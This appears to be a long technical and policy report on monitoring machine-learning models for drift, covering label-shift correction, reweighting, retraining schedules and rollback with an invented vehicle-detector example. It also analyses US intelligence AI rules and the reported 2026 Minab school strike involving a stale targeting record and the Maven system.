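*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of how teams use information from outside a model to monitor it. It gives the example of an online shop where page visits from younger users suddenly drop. As with the music-streaming service, behaviour may have changed or the data may be faulty. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may also have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the team can wait.

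In a longer invented case, a shop's model starts offering 22% more discounts to customers it predicts will leave. The team finds that recorded activity has fallen, but customers' ages have not changed and there was no public holiday. The fall is equally large in every group of customers, which makes a competitor's campaign unlikely. The team traces the activity figures to their source and finds that a software update had left one field empty in about 35% of records. Rerunning the calculation on data from before the update restores the normal figures.

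The survey catalogues methods but does not measure whether they help teams find causes faster. Thirteen of the 94 studies divided the data into meaningful groups, and only three used records of how data flow through a pipeline, the step that solved the invented case.

For the vehicle detector, a team could work in this order.

1. Run some stored raw images through the current software. If the results differ from those recorded at the time, the software has changed.
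2. Compare old and new images of places that seldom change, such as runways. Blur or a change in brightness there points to the sensor.
3. Break the flagged share down by satellite, region, vehicle class and date.

The table shows how the third step can separate two causes, with equal numbers of tiles in the first four rows.

| | Before | Satellite B is faulty | Vehicles in the north are hidden |
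|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite A, north | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Satellite A, south | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Satellite B, north | 6.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Satellite B, south | 6.7% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| All tiles | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

False alarms alone would produce the 4.9% rate, so the detector is finding none of the vehicles in those rows. The comparison works only because both satellites photograph both regions. It also can't distinguish hidden vehicles from vehicles that have left, because departures would produce nearly the same rate, 5.0%. The date can help, since a fault caused by a software update should begin on the day of the update, while crews may take weeks to put up nets. Because the team is comparing many groups at once, it should check any pattern against the next batch of images.

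Once a team has found a fault, it needs to know whether the repair is worth making. The 2026 paper by Leest and colleagues on the music-streaming model offers a way to estimate this without new labels. The team reproduces the fault in old labelled records, for example by deleting the same fields at the same rate. It then weights those records to match the current mix of users, relying only on columns that the fault has not touched. Finally, it scores the model on the weighted records with and without the fault:

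gain from repair = score with this fault removed − score with all current faults

The same weighted records give an estimate of current performance. When the researchers removed data at random, this estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change.

In a 12-week demonstration with five simulated faults, a failed link to user profiles affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have improved performance little. The largest gain that week came from correcting a table of payment types. In week 12, updating an old activity record would have lowered the F1 score, because recall fell more than precision rose. The method also failed to detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled.

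The researchers told the method which faults were present and tested it only on tabular data. A developer of the vehicle detector could try the same idea by blurring old labelled images to match the new ones and measuring recall with and without the blur.

### Matching the response to the change

| Response | Change it suits | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the sensor or pipeline | A technical fault | Images recorded during the fault may be unusable |
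| Correct scores for new class shares | Label shift | Needs a good estimate of the new shares |
| Reweight old data and retrain | Covariate shift towards inputs that were rare before | Cannot supply inputs that were absent |
| Retrain or fine-tune on new data | Covariate shift or concept drift | New labels, testing and time |
| Keep several models | Recurring drift | The software must choose the right one |
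| Narrow the permitted use | A failure confined to known conditions | Lost coverage |
| Return the task to analysts | A failure that people can avoid | Analysts' time |
| Withdraw the tool | A failure that nobody can confine or correct | All of the tool's benefits |

Models affected by drift often need only a simple update. Guan and colleagues describe a comparison of five ways to update a clinical prediction model, in which simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods. In another study they review, researchers chose the type of update by the severity of the problem and needed full retraining only for major shifts. Both studies involved models that predict a patient's risk from medical records. An image detector that has never processed images of snow is more likely to need new training data.

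### Correcting for new class shares

If only the share of vehicle tiles has changed, the team can correct the detector's scores without altering the model. Let π be the old share and π′ the new one. Then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose the share falls from 20% to 2%, and the detector was well calibrated before. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The base odds have fallen from 1/4 to 1/49, so the correction multiplies the old odds by 4/49:

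4 × 4/49 = 0.327, and 0.327 / 1.327 = 25%

The tile looks as much like a vehicle as before, but vehicles are now so rare that three in four tiles with this score contain none.

The correction also changes which tiles are worth flagging. If missing a vehicle is ten times as bad as checking an empty tile, an analyst should check any tile with a probability above 1/11, or 9%. That threshold corresponds to an uncorrected detector score of 9% with the original class shares and 55% with the new ones.

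The corrected score depends on the estimate of the new share. The estimates described earlier could easily range from 0.8% to 3.1%, which would move the corrected score from 11% to 34%. The score also depends on how well calibrated the detector was. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the same correction is a constant shift in the logarithm of the odds. An error in the detector's score stays the same size on that scale, but it can grow when the result is converted back to a probability. If the detector gives 80% when it should give 90%, the corrected score is 25% when it should be 42%.

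*Shift Happens* (2021) recommends adjusting the existing classifier's outputs when training a new one is impossible. Its example is a bank that has issued a new type of credit card and has seen enough fraud to estimate how common it is, but not enough to train on.

The correction does not help the detector tell vehicles from empty ground, because every tile keeps its place in the ranking. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. So if the AUC has clearly fallen on a fresh labelled sample, the vehicles or the ground must also look different, and the correction will not be enough.

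### Reweighting old data

When the mix of terrain changes, developers can retrain the model on the old labelled images but give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) sets out the standard method, which multiplies each training error by the ratio of the new density to the old. Under covariate shift, the weight depends only on the input x:

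w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose the developers have 10,000 images, 5% of snow and the rest of desert, but 70% of the images the tool now processes are of snow. Each snow image gets a weight of 70/5 = 14, and each desert image a weight of 30/95 = 0.32. The weighted collection has the right mix, but 500 images provide 70% of its weight. A common measure of the remaining information is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each image's weight. It gives the number of equally weighted images that would provide similar precision.

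| Snow images in 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | About 1,000 |
| 50 | 140 | About 100 |
| 5 | 1,400 | About 10 |
| 0 | Undefined | No snow to weight |

With five snow images, the model would depend heavily on what those five showed. With none, p_old is zero for snow and the formula divides by zero. However the developers weight the desert images, the collection will still contain only desert. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states the general condition that any input possible in the new data must also have been possible in the old. New sensors, new vehicles and new kinds of camouflage tend to violate it.

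The weights are hard to estimate for images. Software often estimates them by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones, but *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows that this method becomes very inaccurate when the two sets barely overlap. It is therefore least reliable after a large change, which is when the team most needs it.

One remedy is to limit the weights. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the relative density ratio, usually defined as

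p_new(x) / [α p_new(x) + (1 − α) p_old(x)]

which can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1 and five snow images, each gets a weight of about 10 instead of 1,400. Training becomes more stable, but snow then makes up only 1.5% of the total weight, far from the 70% the tool meets in use.

Even accurate weights may help little. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), weighting helps in the long run only if the model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere. A simple model must be less accurate on some terrain, and the weights determine which. A large neural network that can already fit both desert and snow gains less from weighting.

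### Scheduled or triggered retraining

Retraining too often can cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose each month of newer training data prevents at most 50 of the detector's errors a month, and retraining costs as much as 1,000 errors. A team that retrains every month spends the equivalent of 1,000 errors each time to prevent at most 50 more before the next retraining. If it instead retrains once, after six months, it prevents up to 300 errors a month for the rest of the year, or 1,800 in all.

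Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision in this way. They prove that the best number of retrainings over T periods is at most

T − √(α/L)

where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every answer in one period wrong, and L is the most that one period of newer data can change the error rate. Here α = 0.1 and L = 0.005, so the limit for 12 months is seven. That rules out monthly retraining, but the limit is loose, because with these figures a second retraining would not pay for itself. Regol and colleagues also criticise the common practice of retraining after every drift alarm, which they say happens far too often when retraining is expensive. Their own method forecasts how future models will perform from the record of past ones, and it beat the alternatives on seven datasets.

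Retraining on a simple schedule can also work better than waiting for an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations using artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan data. Each policy allowed up to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model took effect only after a delay. One policy retrained on a schedule, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN, the adaptive-window method, detected a change in the errors.

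When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, the schedule did better than the triggered policies after both abrupt and gradual drift, by 8.6 to 16 points on the artificial data and by up to 27 points on the network records. The triggered policies did better only when the data alternated between two states. The threshold policy often used up its retrainings before the drift began, while ADWIN missed gradual drift and left many of its retrainings unused.

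The threshold policy's poor result may be partly due to its settings. On the artificial data, the normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy retrained when the rate over the last 200 answers exceeded 27%. Chance alone makes a rate based on 200 answers vary by about three percentage points, so false alarms were inevitable. The drift also always began halfway through, so the scheduled policy was certain to retrain many times afterwards.

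Dasari also tested a model that was updated slightly after every labelled example. With this model, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. However, the model was simple and linear, and it received every label immediately, which is rarely possible in intelligence work.

### The price of stable reliability

Rahman and Tabassum examine the trade-off between stable reliability and the cost of intervening. They used their loan records to compare four policies over the nine years from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 5 to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration, and measured instability as the average yearly value of

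|change in AUC| + |change in calibration error|

The triggered policy compared each year's loans with recent ones. If the difference was small, it did nothing. If the difference was moderate and calibration was poor, it recalibrated the model. If the difference was large, it retrained the model.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
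| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's improvement in AUC at roughly a quarter of the cost. At the study's prices, those three updates should cost 7, so the total of 12 may include 5 for the initial training. Recalibrating every year improved calibration on average but made it less steady, because each adjustment also fitted noise in a single year's loans.

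The evidence that triggered updates made the model more stable is weaker. The stability measure counts improvements as well as losses, and when Rahman and Tabassum counted only harmful changes, yearly retraining did slightly better. The margins of error overlap widely and are unreliable, because they were calculated by resampling single years even though the measure depends on the order of the years. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they reported the results.

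These results don't contradict Dasari's, because Dasari gave every policy the same number of retrainings, whereas here the yearly schedule retrained the model nine times and the triggered policy retrained it once. A fair test of the trigger would compare it with a single retraining at a fixed date, which neither study did. For a tool whose labels arrive late, a modest schedule seems the safer default, with an extra retraining when a team has diagnosed a change that new data can fix.

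### What to train on

Whether to keep old data depends on the kind of shift. After covariate shift, old images still have the right labels and help the model if earlier conditions return. Guan and colleagues describe a hospital study in which retraining on the full history was more robust than repeatedly updating on recent data alone. Repeated updates could also cause more false alarms while the AUC appeared stable. After concept drift, old labels can be wrong. If an armed group's phrase for food now means ammunition, the team should relabel or drop the old messages that contain it.

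There is no standard amount of new data for retraining. The team can train versions of the model with 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 new images and test each on the same separate set of new images. If recall rises by ten points between 250 and 500 images but by only one point between 1,000 and 2,000, more images of the same kind will add little. The team also has to reserve some labelled images for testing. If it has 300 new labelled vehicle tiles, it can train on 200 and test on the other 100, which is enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about six points.

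Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of new examples, needs less data than starting again, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. The invented figures below show a detector's recall before and after fine-tuning on snow alone.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 90% | 81% |
| Snow | 60% | 84% |
| 30% desert, 70% snow | 69% | 83% |

The new version is better for the current work but worse if the unit returns to the desert. According to Guan and colleagues, developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model, or freezing some of its components. They also warn that models may forget rare conditions, which for a vehicle detector could mean the missile launcher with only a few hundred images.

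An alternative is to keep both models. If software sends desert tiles to the old model and snow tiles to the new one, recall across both kinds of tile rises to 86%. That advantage disappears if the software sends more than about 14% of tiles to the wrong model. Using several models therefore suits conditions that are easy to recognise, such as season or sensor type, but it also multiplies the work of testing and monitoring.

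### Testing and rollback

Before retraining, the team should decide what the new version must achieve. For the detector, it might require recall to rise by at least ten points on snow and fall by no more than two on desert. The version in the table would fail that test despite its higher average. The test images should include old conditions, recent ones and known failures, and none should appear in the training data. If an opponent might have planted decoys or corrupted the data, the team also needs labels from an independent source.

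The new version can then run alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing its results to analysts. Labellers check a random sample of tiles, plus extra tiles on which the versions disagree. This can reveal problems that tests on stored images would miss, such as software that crops live images differently. The team might then release the new version to one unit before giving it to everyone.

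Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one fails. The team should keep the old model together with its processing software, flagging threshold and reference set, because an old model may fail when it receives images prepared for a new one. The team should also record which version produced each detection, so that analysts can review the results of a faulty version. Rolling back removes the new version's errors but also brings back the old version's, so if the old version missed vehicles in snow, the unit still needs to restrict its use there or find another way to search snowy ground.

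### Classified networks and scarce labels

Slow releases limit how often retraining can help. A team with a 90-day release cycle, like that of the 18th Airborne Corps, can retrain only about four times a year if it must release each version before starting the next, even if its policy calls for monthly updates. Each model's newest images are 90 days old at release and 180 days old when the next version replaces it. In Dasari's simulations, delays longer than the interval between retrainings halved the effective number of retrainings.

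This favours responses that cleared staff can carry out on the network, such as changing a threshold, correcting for changes in how common each class is, or barring the tool's use on certain terrain. In peacetime, an agency can also prepare models for snow, jungle and different sensors and store them on the network. Switching to a tested model could then take only hours, provided the agency had foreseen the need for it.

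A shortage of labels is another reason to prefer small adjustments. Recalibration may change only one or two numbers, so a few hundred labels can be enough, whereas retraining a large network usually requires thousands. Guan and colleagues say fine-tuning is useful when labels are few but the original model's features still apply.

Their review also covers domain adaptation, which can use unlabelled new images. One version trains the model so that the embeddings of old and new images have similar distributions. This can correct for a new sensor, but it can do harm if the proportion of each class has also changed. If 20% of the old tiles and 2% of the new ones contain vehicles, forcing the distributions to match may give some empty tiles embeddings similar to those of tiles with vehicles. The team would still need some labels to check for this.

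### Synthetic data as a substitute

Guan and colleagues suggest using synthetic medical data to represent rare cases, simulate shifts and test drift alarms before deployment. They consider this promising but warn that making the data realistic remains a challenge. Their proposal is weak evidence for replacing real images with synthetic ones in military work.

If all the artificial training images contain launchers and all the empty scenes are real photographs, the detector may learn to recognise artificial images instead of launchers. Developers can reduce this risk by using the same software to generate empty scenes too.

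The only convincing way to check whether artificial images improve a detector is to test it on real ones. Suppose developers have 300 photographs of a launcher. They can train one detector on 200 of them and another on the same 200 plus 5,000 artificial images, then test both on the remaining 100. If the first finds 70 launchers and the second finds 82, the artificial images have probably helped under those conditions. The developers still would not know how well the detector performs on a launcher with a new kind of cover.

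### Restricting or withdrawing a tool

A team can restrict how a tool is used while still looking for the cause or waiting for a new model. It might bar the detector from use on snowy scenes, on images from one satellite or for a particular purpose. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* describes similar rules in studies of self-driving cars, where a limit on speed can depend on rainfall. Software should enforce such limits where it can, because an analyst in a hurry may not know that the tool is outside its approved conditions.

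The right restriction depends on how people use the results. In the case where nets halved the detector's recall, it missed 110 of the 200 vehicle tiles among 10,000. About 15% of its flags were still right, compared with 2% of tiles chosen at random, so it could still help analysts decide where to look first. But it had become a poor way to rule areas out. If the tiles were independent, the chance that a group of 100 unflagged tiles contained at least one vehicle tile rose from about 19% before the nets to 69% afterwards. The agency could therefore keep using the detector to find vehicles but stop using it to declare an area empty.

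Analysts often cannot take back the whole task. Reviewing 100,000 tiles a day at five seconds each would take 20 people seven hours each, whereas checking the detector's flags takes about nine hours in total. A commander may have to choose a few areas for full human review and accept that nobody will search the rest. Human review also does not help against nets that fool both the detector and people.

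Withdrawing a tool makes sense when the team cannot confine the failure to known conditions, or when false alarms take up more of the analysts' time than the tool saves. Guan and colleagues report that in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A change in the mix of patients had caused it to give false alerts.

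Switching a tool off does not remove its past results from databases and reports. If the detector's recall fell on 3 March and the team withdrew it on 20 April, analysts should review the areas it marked as empty between those dates. Those results may still be in use, and the detector can no longer correct them by flagging something it missed.

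## Monitoring rules and the 2026 Minab school strike

Even when a team detects drift in time and knows how to respond, someone must have the duty and authority to act. US law and intelligence policy assign part of that duty but largely let agencies decide how often to test a model and how much lost accuracy to accept. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 involved a stale record and, as far as anyone has shown, not a drifting model. It is relevant because, according to press reports, the military's own databases had marked the information as out of date and commanders went ahead anyway.

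### What Congress asked for

The main statute is section 3334m in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. In December 2023, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, one year to write a set of policies on AI. They must include minimum guidelines for evaluating how well models perform, "such as by" specifying:

- the conditions for continuous monitoring, and for retraining or retiring a model because of its performance
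- how to set performance objectives and enforce them in contracts with suppliers
- how to audit a model, and which documents an auditor should receive
- when to test a model against deliberate attempts to undermine it

The words "such as by" suggest that the listed guidelines are examples, so a director could argue that different guidelines would also satisfy the law. The director must write the policies, but the section does not itself require any agency to monitor a model.

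The policies must also cover how to track which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. Suppose a second program estimates the number of vehicles in a region from the share of tiles that the imaginary vehicle detector flags, using the formula for label shift and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The developers then retrain the detector and halve its false-alarm rate. If 2% of tiles contain vehicles, the detector now flags 4.25% of all tiles, and the second program calculates that −0.9% contain vehicles. This impossible result occurs because the second program still uses the old false-alarm rate. A smaller change to the detector could produce a wrong number that looked plausible.

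### What the directive requires

Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), turns some of this into rules for agencies. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, 26 days after the deadline in the statute, though other policies may already have addressed some of the same issues.

Agencies must test their AI to identify "unexpected performance shifts". They can test continuously or at intervals they choose, as long as this maintains "necessary performance", which the directive does not define. An agency that tests its vehicle detector every week and one that tests it once a year could therefore both comply. If recall collapses on a random day, the first agency will find out after three or four days on average and the second after six months, assuming each test is sensitive enough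 to reveal the problem.

The directive sets no conditions for retraining or retiring a model, although the statute gives such conditions as an example of what the guidelines could cover. It makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for overseeing a model until it is removed from use, and it requires a process for handling performance outside the expected range. Standards that ODNI or the agencies have written under the directive may contain more precise conditions. For the vehicle detector, a usable rule might require the unit to stop using it to declare areas in a region empty if it finds 84 or fewer of 100 randomly sampled vehicle tiles there. An auditor could check compliance with that rule, but could not check "necessary performance" until someone defined it numerically.

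Agencies must also periodically audit their AI and the associated data. Each agency audits itself, and its own staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive doesn't require agencies to publish these results, so outsiders may not know whether an agency has found a drifting model or looked for one. Before using a tool for a new purpose, an agency must decide that the tool is appropriate for it. This rule could apply when a commander wants to move a detector from desert to jungle, if the agency treats new terrain as a new purpose.

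An agency that expects to change its AI in a way that could significantly harm another agency's work must tell the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days beforehand. The Pentagon aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. To meet both deadlines, an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon would have to give notice of such a change by the day of the release, before it could test the public version.

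### Waivers and exemptions

An agency can waive the minimum risk practices, but it must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days of issuing or renewing it. That officer makes the waiver available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The directive does not require either official to approve the waiver first.

A waiver can be reasonable in the first days of a war, when an agency may have a detector that nobody has tested in the new region. The detector may still find more vehicles than a few tired analysts could. However, the data are also likely to differ most from the training images in those conditions. A waiver would be safer if it listed the untested conditions and had an expiry date, and if the analysts who used the results could read it.

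The minimum practices come from National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued on 24 October 2024, and from a companion framework. ODNI amended its directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, after President Trump's executive orders of 20 January 2025. The amended version removes the role of the community's diversity office but keeps the same wording on testing and waivers and still cites the 2024 memorandum. The White House has since issued a new memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which contains the rule on suppliers' changes described earlier. A reviewer should therefore ask an agency for a written list of the minimum practices it currently follows.

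The directive also has gaps in scope. It mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified. It also exempts tools that a parent department provides, if they are not for intelligence purposes and do not run on intelligence networks. This second exemption probably covers much of the office work on GenAI.mil. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the Minab strike, is a military command and not an intelligence agency, so the directive may not have applied to its targeting staff. It does apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the NGA.

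### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to Straight Arrow News, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

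The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, which the United States had classified as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The main targeting database kept that classification as the site changed over the following years.

| Date | The site | What US analysts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base share one compound | |
| 2016–2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide them | |
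| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | |
| 2019 | | One analyst records the changes in a separate system |
| Later years | | Analysts review the building again but do not update the main database |
| December 2025 | An image shows people in the school yard | |

The sources differ slightly on the date of the dividing wall. Straight Arrow News describes a fence visible by 2016, and the Los Angeles Times describes work that appears to have been complete by 2017. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports the later reviews. 袁 (2026) reports the December image in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, an article on CNN's findings from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

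Accounts of the imagery behind the target are harder to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and markings visible in 2018. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, writes that much of the intelligence for the first targets was more than ten years old. Perhaps the image was newer than the rest of the record, or was too coarse to show a playground. In either case, the classification was years out of date.

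Most of the details in these articles come from two investigations, one by CNN and one by Bloomberg, so the articles do not independently confirm one another. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits those investigations with the findings that also appear in the Los Angeles Times. Both relied on anonymous officials. Bloomberg's sources included people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who were well placed to know its findings but could also choose what to disclose. CNN and Bloomberg both reported that the record was outdated and that a note about the changes never reached the main database, which makes those points more credible than details that only one of them reported.

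### Why the warnings did not stop the strike

CNN's sources said that both the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the Pentagon's older targeting database, and MARS, the system designed to replace it, carried warnings about old records. According to CNN, the warnings made clear that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Senior commanders approved some of the targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

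The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to 袁, Pentagon leaders had been pressing officers to supply targets quickly, and analysts updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats first. Many records of fixed sites, which had lower priority, were still unchecked when the war began.

That order makes sense for protecting American forces, because a mobile launcher's recorded position can become wrong within hours. But it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error can do. A missile aimed at a launcher that has driven away will often hit empty ground, while one aimed at a barracks that has become a clinic will hit patients. A list ordered by likely harm to civilians would have put buildings with old records much nearer the top.

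A small calculation suggests how many errors an old list can contain. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 targets are fixed sites with ten-year-old records, and that 1% of such sites change their use each year. The expected number of wrong records is

300 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 29

If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare each record with a recent image, checking all 300 takes 50 hours, or ten hours each for five analysts. Real target checks involve more than comparing images, and some changes in how a site is used can't be seen from above. At Minab, though, the play markings had been visible since 2018, and an image from two months before the strike showed people in the yard.

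By the same figures, if all 300 old records carry an age warning, only about one warning in ten points to a real error, which helps explain why people might ignore them. A commander who dismisses a warning will usually be right about that site, just as an engineer who dismisses frequent drift alarms usually is. Neither Straight Arrow News nor Aydogan says how many targets carried a warning at the start of the war, so it is unclear how much the warnings distinguished the school from hundreds of other entries.

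A warning that combined a record's age with evidence of change would have been much more specific. The 2019 note contained such evidence, but the analyst had entered it in a system that was not connected to the main database. Someone had to transfer it, and it remains unclear whose job that was. Aydogan writes that the finding was also not passed up to decision-makers. NDTV reports that Pentagon investigators were still examining why the classification had never changed.

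Responsibility was therefore spread over many people and several years. A US official said in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. But the commanders who approved the targets, unlike the analyst in 2019, could have postponed a strike on a fixed site until somebody had looked at a recent image.

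The main argument against such a delay is that surprise would be lost and weapons left intact on the first day could kill American troops on the second. This argument is strong when the target is a launcher that is ready to fire, but much weaker when it is a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade. According to the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

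### What staff expected of Maven

Centcom's staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the system, said that the company was not responsible for data quality or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that staff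 who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir may be right about the contract, but the division of work could still have been unsafe. If the staff believed that Maven was checking the records and Palantir believed that the government was, both could have done what they thought was their job while no one checked the records. Following the statute's example about performance objectives, a contract could require the software to display the date of the newest image used for each target, or to block any record above a certain age until a named officer releases it. It could also require the screen where staff choose targets to state plainly what the software does not check.

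Under Directive 505, intelligence staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with, and they remain responsible for decisions based on its results. This is sensible, but people who wrongly believe that a tool checks for old data have no obvious reason to look for a correction.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but it is impossible to judge how well they work without knowing how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised. They can compare only the information that Maven receives, so they will not detect an inconsistency if a note like the one from 2019 sits in an unconnected system. They could also encourage staff to do fewer checks of their own.

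The Minab site also was not reviewed by the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map schools and hospitals near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it cut them by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. The review was not compulsory, but it had become routine in recent years. According to the officials, the cuts were only part of the reason it didn't happen, because the military had also decided not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, although a map of nearby schools might have.

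### A stale record, not demonstrated drift

The entry "Revolutionary Guard facility" may once have described the whole compound accurately, but it became a stale record when the building's use changed. Calling the strike a case of model drift would require evidence that a model had become less accurate because its inputs, or the right answers for them, had changed. The published accounts do not show this. Maven's poor scores in jungle and snow, described earlier, concern models that find objects in images, and nobody has reported that such a model mistook the school for a military building.

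Zee News notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Some headlines go further than the evidence. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", and its article attributes the deaths to overreliance on AI. People working from the same database without AI would have started from the same wrong entry. They would also have taken longer to go through the list, which might have given somebody time to notice the school, or might only have led them to check fewer targets. Maven's speed may therefore have contributed to the error even if all its models worked as designed.

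Preventing the error required somebody to check the database entry against the site, as with any stale record. A two-sample test would not have revealed it, because one school among thousands of buildings hardly changes the distribution of the images, and retraining Maven's object detectors would not have corrected the database. Software can help choose which entries to check first, for example by comparing dated images of each location and flagging new walls or entrances.

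The Pentagon's full report might change this assessment if it shows that Maven ranked the school highly because a model misclassified recent images. Drift could then have played a part, but nothing published so far points to that.

### The review that should correct the database

A review after a strike can check a targeting database as fresh labels check a model, by establishing the truth about a site and exposing errors that may affect other entries. CNN reported in July 2026 that the standard process has three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

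Officials disagree about whether this was a lapse. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have. The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. Other sources said only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though it could have helped commanders avoid mistakes in the strikes they were still ordering on Iran.

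Investigators can have legitimate reasons to restrict interviews, since witnesses may influence one another and the findings could lead to disciplinary action. However, the military could still have circulated a technical warning without names or testimony. If one entry was wrong because two systems were not connected, others probably were too, so the military could have told every targeting team to look at a recent image of each fixed site with an old record and to search the separate system for notes.

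In a letter dated 8 October 2026, lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had neither publicly acknowledged responsibility for the strike nor released the findings of its investigation (Office of Rep. Jason Crow, 2026). Later that month, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the midterms at the earliest, although no final decision had been made (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, but officials had told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months.

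A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days after it is completed. As described, this would let the Pentagon largely control the timing, because the 30 days would not start while it said the investigation was unfinished. The Senate's draft also included language meant to force publication, and negotiators were still working on a final text. The report remained unpublished in November, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

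### Evidence that a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer might be an inspector general, a congressional committee's staff or a senior officer about to approve a tool. Policies and accuracy scores are not enough to show that people will act on a warning, so the reviewer should ask for records of five things.

| Evidence | What to request | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The person who must respond to an alarm, and a deputy | A committee, a vacant post or "the supplier" |
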